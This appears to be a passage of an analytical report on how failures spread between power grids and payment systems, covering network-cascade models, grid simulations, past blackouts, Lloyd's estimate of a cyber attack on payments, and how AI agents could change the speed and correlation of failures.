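If each node has *k* links on average, a single random network keeps a main cluster as long as more than 1/*k* of its nodes remain. Two networks that depend fully on each other need more than 2.4554/*k*. With an average of four links per node, the thresholds are 25% and about 61%, so a single network can lose nearly three-quarters of its nodes, but the pair collapses after losing about 39%.

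The pair also collapses without much warning. A single network's main cluster shrinks gradually towards nothing as more nodes fail. In the coupled pair, about 31% of the nodes still work just above the threshold, and almost none work just below it. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, identifies this abrupt collapse as the main difference between single and interdependent networks.

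Well-connected nodes, or hubs, also protect coupled networks from random failures much less than they protect single ones. A random failure in a single network is unlikely to hit one of the few hubs. But a hub in the coupled model may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and stop when that node is cut off.

#### How well the assumptions fit

The thresholds cannot describe a real grid directly, because power grids are not random networks and their nodes don't all stop when a control computer does. For example, a model of the Polish high-voltage grid used in later research has 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, or about 2.4 links per node. According to the formula, two random networks with so few links would have no working main cluster even before anything failed.

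The collapse is much milder when fewer nodes depend on the other network. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a later work with the same title, covers this partial dependence. If only half of the nodes in each network need a partner, and half of the first network's nodes fail as before, about 37% of the first network and 64% of the second keep working under the extended equations, compared with none under full dependence.

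Some connections can also limit failures. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) modelled pairs of networks based on real power grids, in which an overloaded node passes its load to its neighbours. Raising the connectivity between the networks from 0.0005 to 0.075 cut the chance of a large cascade in one network by 70%, because the other could absorb some of the load. Adding more connections made large cascades more likely again, partly because overloads in the neighbouring network could spread back. The benefit does not carry over to payments, because a bank cannot absorb a grid's surplus load.

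*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) gave the most realistic reply. In the simple models, a failure spreads to neighbouring nodes. In a real grid, when a power line fails, its electricity moves to every parallel route at once, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away, as happened repeatedly in a 1996 blackout in the western United States. A real grid's communication network also helps the control centre measure overloads and reduce supply or demand before more lines fail.

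Korkali and colleagues simulated random failures in the Polish grid model. After each failure, generators adjusted their output slightly, and if that was not enough, some customers lost power. The control centre could then act at any site it could still reach through the communication network. The most overloaded line then disconnected, and the sequence repeated until no line was overloaded or 30 simulated minutes had passed. The researchers measured how often the grid still supplied at least half of the original demand at the end.

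They compared three versions of the link between the grid and its communications.

| Version | What happens at a site when the other network fails | Effect of connecting more sites |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Communications keep running on batteries | The grid becomes more robust |
| Intermediate | Communications may fail, and are more likely to when more local customers lose power | The grid becomes more robust, but by less |
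| Vulnerable | Generators and customers disconnect as soon as communications fail | The grid becomes less robust |

Connecting the two networks therefore did harm only when losing communications immediately stopped the electrical equipment. Grid companies design their systems to avoid this. Their control networks mostly have battery backup, and a power station that loses contact with the control centre can keep running on its local controls.

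The study's simulations covered only half an hour, which leaves an important gap for long outages. The intermediate version also based the chance of a communications failure on how much local power was lost, without counting hours on battery. A site with four hours of battery would look safe in such a simulation but could still fail in a nine-hour blackout like Chile's. The models are more useful for the first minutes of a cascade, and the backup-time test is more useful for the hours after it.

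Italy's blackout of September 2003 shows the difference between spreading a blackout and prolonging it. The 2010 work on partial dependence gives an example in which one power station's failure stops control servers, which shuts down more stations until more than half of the system is dark. Korkali and colleagues point to reports that communications failures in Italy slowed the restoration, which prolonged the blackout but did not spread it. Spain and Portugal had similar trouble with voice links when they restarted their grids in 2025. For people without electricity, a longer blackout can be as harmful as a wider one, and it is more likely to outlast the fuel for a bank's generators.

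#### What past incidents show

*Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010) used a database of more than 4,500 serious disruptions reported in the news up to June 2009. In Europe, fewer sectors drove cascades than many models suggested, and reports of failures spreading in both directions were rare. This is evidence against treating the back-and-forth collapse in the random-network model as typical. But journalists rarely know enough about a company's systems to notice a failure returning to where it began, and the data end in 2009, when banks relied much less on cloud companies.

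Power grids and payment systems lack the fast two-way dependence that makes the random networks collapse. A card purchase needs electricity at that moment, but a power station can wait days or weeks to be paid. A blackout can therefore stop payments immediately, but the missed payments cannot affect the power supply until long after the blackout has ended.

#### The US Energy Department's modelling

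Governments now want models of specific places. In November 2026, US Energy Department officials said AI was helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another (Federal News Network, *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations*, 2026).

Such a model could improve on the random networks if it included measured backup times, fuel contracts and shared suppliers, but private companies hold most of that information and have good reasons to keep it confidential. Officials' descriptions also cannot replace testing the model. A useful test would be to give it only the information available before a past blackout, then check whether it predicted which services stopped and in what order. The results may never become public, because an accurate map of dependencies would also help an attacker.

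### Five chains compared

Published work discusses five main ways for trouble to pass between power and payments, or to reach both. The evidence for them differs greatly.

| Chain | Evidence | Delay | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout to retail payments | Observed in Spain, Portugal and Chile | None in shops without backup; minutes for most cash machines; hours for phone networks | Generators, offline card approval, cash |
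| Blackout to interbank settlement | Partly observed: banks lost mains power but kept settling | Until generator fuel runs out | Backup power, distant second sites, fuel deliveries |
| Settlement outage to power trading | Only modelled or inferred from market rules | About a day for futures; days to weeks for delivered power | Later deadlines, central bank loans, dispatch without payment |
| Price spike to utility default | Observed in Texas in 2021; state aid was available in Europe in 2022 | A day for margin calls; about two weeks for the largest Texan bankruptcy | Collateral, credit limits, state loans |
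| Shared supplier to both | Partly observed: payments stopped, but the power stayed on | Seconds to hours | Staged updates, separate suppliers, private grid networks |

#### From a blackout to payments

The first chain has by far the strongest evidence, because researchers in several countries measured it with transaction data. The protections are improving. Mastercard is introducing a requirement that new cards and terminals be able to approve purchases of up to €200 offline, according to *Bezahlen beim Stromausfall* (2026) in the German trade publication IT Finanzmagazin. The change will take years to reach every customer if banks wait for old cards to expire. It would have helped few of the Spanish shops that closed because their tills had no power.

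Estonia has 50 to 60 emergency cash machines with their own power source, according to J.P. Morgan's *Inside the race for payments resilience*, a sponsored feature. That is roughly one for every 25,000 people. If each person needed one withdrawal a week and each withdrawal took two minutes, a machine working day and night could serve about 5,000 people. Most people would still need cards that work offline or cash they already had at home.

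The evidence on settlement is weaker, because the euro system's computers were outside the blackout. A blackout that lasted several days, or covered both the main and the backup site, would be a much harder test, and no central bank is publicly known to have faced one.

#### From payments to power

Nobody has documented a settlement outage that disrupted electricity trading or the power supply. The euro outage of February 2025 is reassuring about outages that end the same day, but it is weak evidence about longer ones because, by the backup-time test, eight hours would be too short to affect power companies.

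The causes of the Iberian blackout are not evidence that a payment failure can spread to the grid either. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the final expert report, attributes the blackout to a combination of technical factors, including grid oscillations and gaps in voltage control.

Failures can also spread more slowly through prices, because a blackout can raise electricity suppliers' costs weeks after power returns. BBVA Research's *After the Blackout* (2025) found that the Iberian day-ahead market operated normally after the blackout. In May, however, the Spanish grid operator spent more on keeping the system secure, which raised wholesale prices. The increase was not on the scale of the Texan price spike of 2021.

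#### From a supplier to both

Failures at shared suppliers have so far disrupted payments much more than power, but the difference may not last. It depends on grid companies keeping their control systems separate, and each new cloud or AI service that a control room relies on reduces that separation.

Payments also have few providers to fall back on. Mastercard and Visa handled 42% of the value of European card payments in 2025, according to a market research firm's figures cited by J.P. Morgan. J.P. Morgan sells payment services to businesses and benefits from their concern about resilience, but it did not produce the figure. A serious fault at either network would affect many banks at once, however good their backups were.

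### Lloyd's estimate of an attack on payments

The largest published estimate of what a payment failure could cost is $3.5 trillion over five years. It comes from the insurance market Lloyd's (2023), which worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model a cyber attack on a major payment system that disrupts businesses around the world. The figure is an average across three levels of severity, weighted by their probability. The United States would lose $1.1 trillion, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion.

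| Severity | Lost output over five years | Probability given |
|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% |
| Severe | Roughly $9 trillion, implied by the average | 0.50% |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% |

Multiplying the $3.5 trillion loss by the total probability gives an expected loss of about $140 billion. World output was a little over $100 trillion in 2023, so the $3.5 trillion is less than 1% of five years' output. Most of the loss would come in the first year, and Lloyd's assumed a full recovery by the third.

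The probabilities are ambiguous because Lloyd's describes them as the chances of an attack within five years but also calls the mildest level a 1-in-30-year event. An event that happens once in 30 years on average has about a 16% chance of happening within five, nearly five times the published figure. If the 1-in-30-year description is right, the expected loss would be more than $600 billion. Lloyd's own total matches the lower, five-year probabilities.

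The method matters more than the exact number. Few attacks of this kind have happened, so the researchers had to estimate probabilities from historical references and published work. Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* acknowledges that the estimates will change as the threat does. Lloyd's also sells cyber insurance and received more than a fifth of the world's cyber premiums, so it has an interest in drawing attention to large uninsured losses.

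But Lloyd's called the scenario extreme and said such an attack would be difficult, because most payment companies run their own software, have few dependencies in common and keep different payment systems apart. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reported that the researchers did not consider the attack likely, and that British government research had also found a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely.

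Two of these assumptions look weaker than they did in 2023. The faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 and the London cloud outage in 2026 each affected many financial companies at once, so shared dependencies probably matter more than Lloyd's assumed. Lloyd's also expected that only an extremely sophisticated attack could affect the whole system, but AI models now do work that once required scarce experts. The separation between card payments and interbank settlement has held up better, since cards kept working during the euro settlement outage and settlement kept working during the Danish card outage.

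Lloyd's included disruption to infrastructure that cannot operate normally without a payment network, but did not publish a separate estimate for electricity. Its scenario therefore does not show how long power stations could run without being paid. The fuel costs and payment deadlines of actual power companies are a better guide to that than a global total.

### What an AI agent changes

An AI agent could make an existing failure begin sooner, affect more places at once or look the same at many companies, but it does not create a new connection between power and payments. These three effects matter to the backup-time test in different ways.

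#### Speed

An agent can act in seconds, but a failure spreads only if it outlasts the backup. Speed therefore matters most where people have the least time to react, such as in software updates that reach thousands of machines within minutes. It matters much less for the chain from settlement to power trading, where market operators have days to relax deadlines or arrange loans. An agent that makes a thousand wrong payments in a minute may ruin its owner, but it doesn't make a power station's fuel run out any sooner.

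Faster action can also help. In the simulations by Korkali and colleagues, the grid became more robust because the control centre could respond while lines were overloaded. An AI agent that reduced demand correctly in those moments could prevent a blackout, which people are often too slow to do.

#### Many places at once

Backup plans usually assume that outside help is available. A bank can expect a fuel delivery or a repair crew when few other customers need one, but not when hundreds of organisations call on the same morning. Each repair therefore takes longer when many places fail at once, and some outages outlast backups that would otherwise have been sufficient.

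The CrowdStrike update, which left some companies repairing computers for days, showed the effect without any AI agent. Tronco reports that AI is making cyber attacks faster and larger. Authorities can prepare for this by checking whether the companies in an area all rely on the same few repair firms and fuel suppliers.

#### Many copies of one model

Companies that use the same AI model may make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose 20 companies each have an agent with a 1% chance of mishandling a particular event. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that five or more fail together is roughly one in 750,000. If all 20 agents react identically, the chance that all 20 companies fail together is one in 100. Each company fails equally often on average in both cases, so a company looking only at its own record would not notice the difference.

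Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, because companies give them different instructions, data and permissions. The closest published example is the Australian batteries that held back power in similar ways when they used the same bidding software. Companies can reduce the risk by using a different model, or a simple fixed rule, to check the agent's most important actions.

#### Separate access

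Most companies' agents have access to only one of the two systems. A trading agent at an electricity supplier has no permission to change a bank's software, and a maintenance agent at a card processor cannot operate a substation. So for both systems to fail together, either something must go wrong in each or in a supplier they share, or a failure in one must last long enough to reach the other. Even a model as good at breaking into networks as the models in the UK AI Security Institute's tests has to break into each system separately.

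Keeping access to the two systems separate protects least against a blackout, which stops many payments without anyone touching a payment system. It protects the power supply better, because a payment failure is slow to affect it. Suppliers to both industries need particular care, because one error could reach both. If they use agents to maintain their customers' systems, they can limit each agent to one customer or one region.

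Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that these separations may weaken in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. They expect AI to replace more human labour in critical infrastructure over time, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse a decision. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which has exposed them to cyber attacks ever since.

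An AI agent that only checks for fraud at a bank can do limited harm, but one that can change a card processor's software could do far more. Comparing a bank's AI failure that might cause an unnecessary fraud alert with a utility's that might cut off electricity or water therefore understates the danger at banks.

Their most important point for power and payments is that AI itself needs electricity, water, data centres and telecoms. If a grid control room could not work without a model in a distant data centre, the grid and the data centre would depend on each other. This is the kind of two-way dependence that made the random networks collapse. The data centre's batteries and generators would delay the problem but not remove it, especially during a black start.

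Grid companies can avoid this by making sure that losing an AI service never stops a generator or opens a switch. The equipment should continue on its local controls, as in the ideal and intermediate versions of the Polish simulation, and staff should practise running the grid without the AI.
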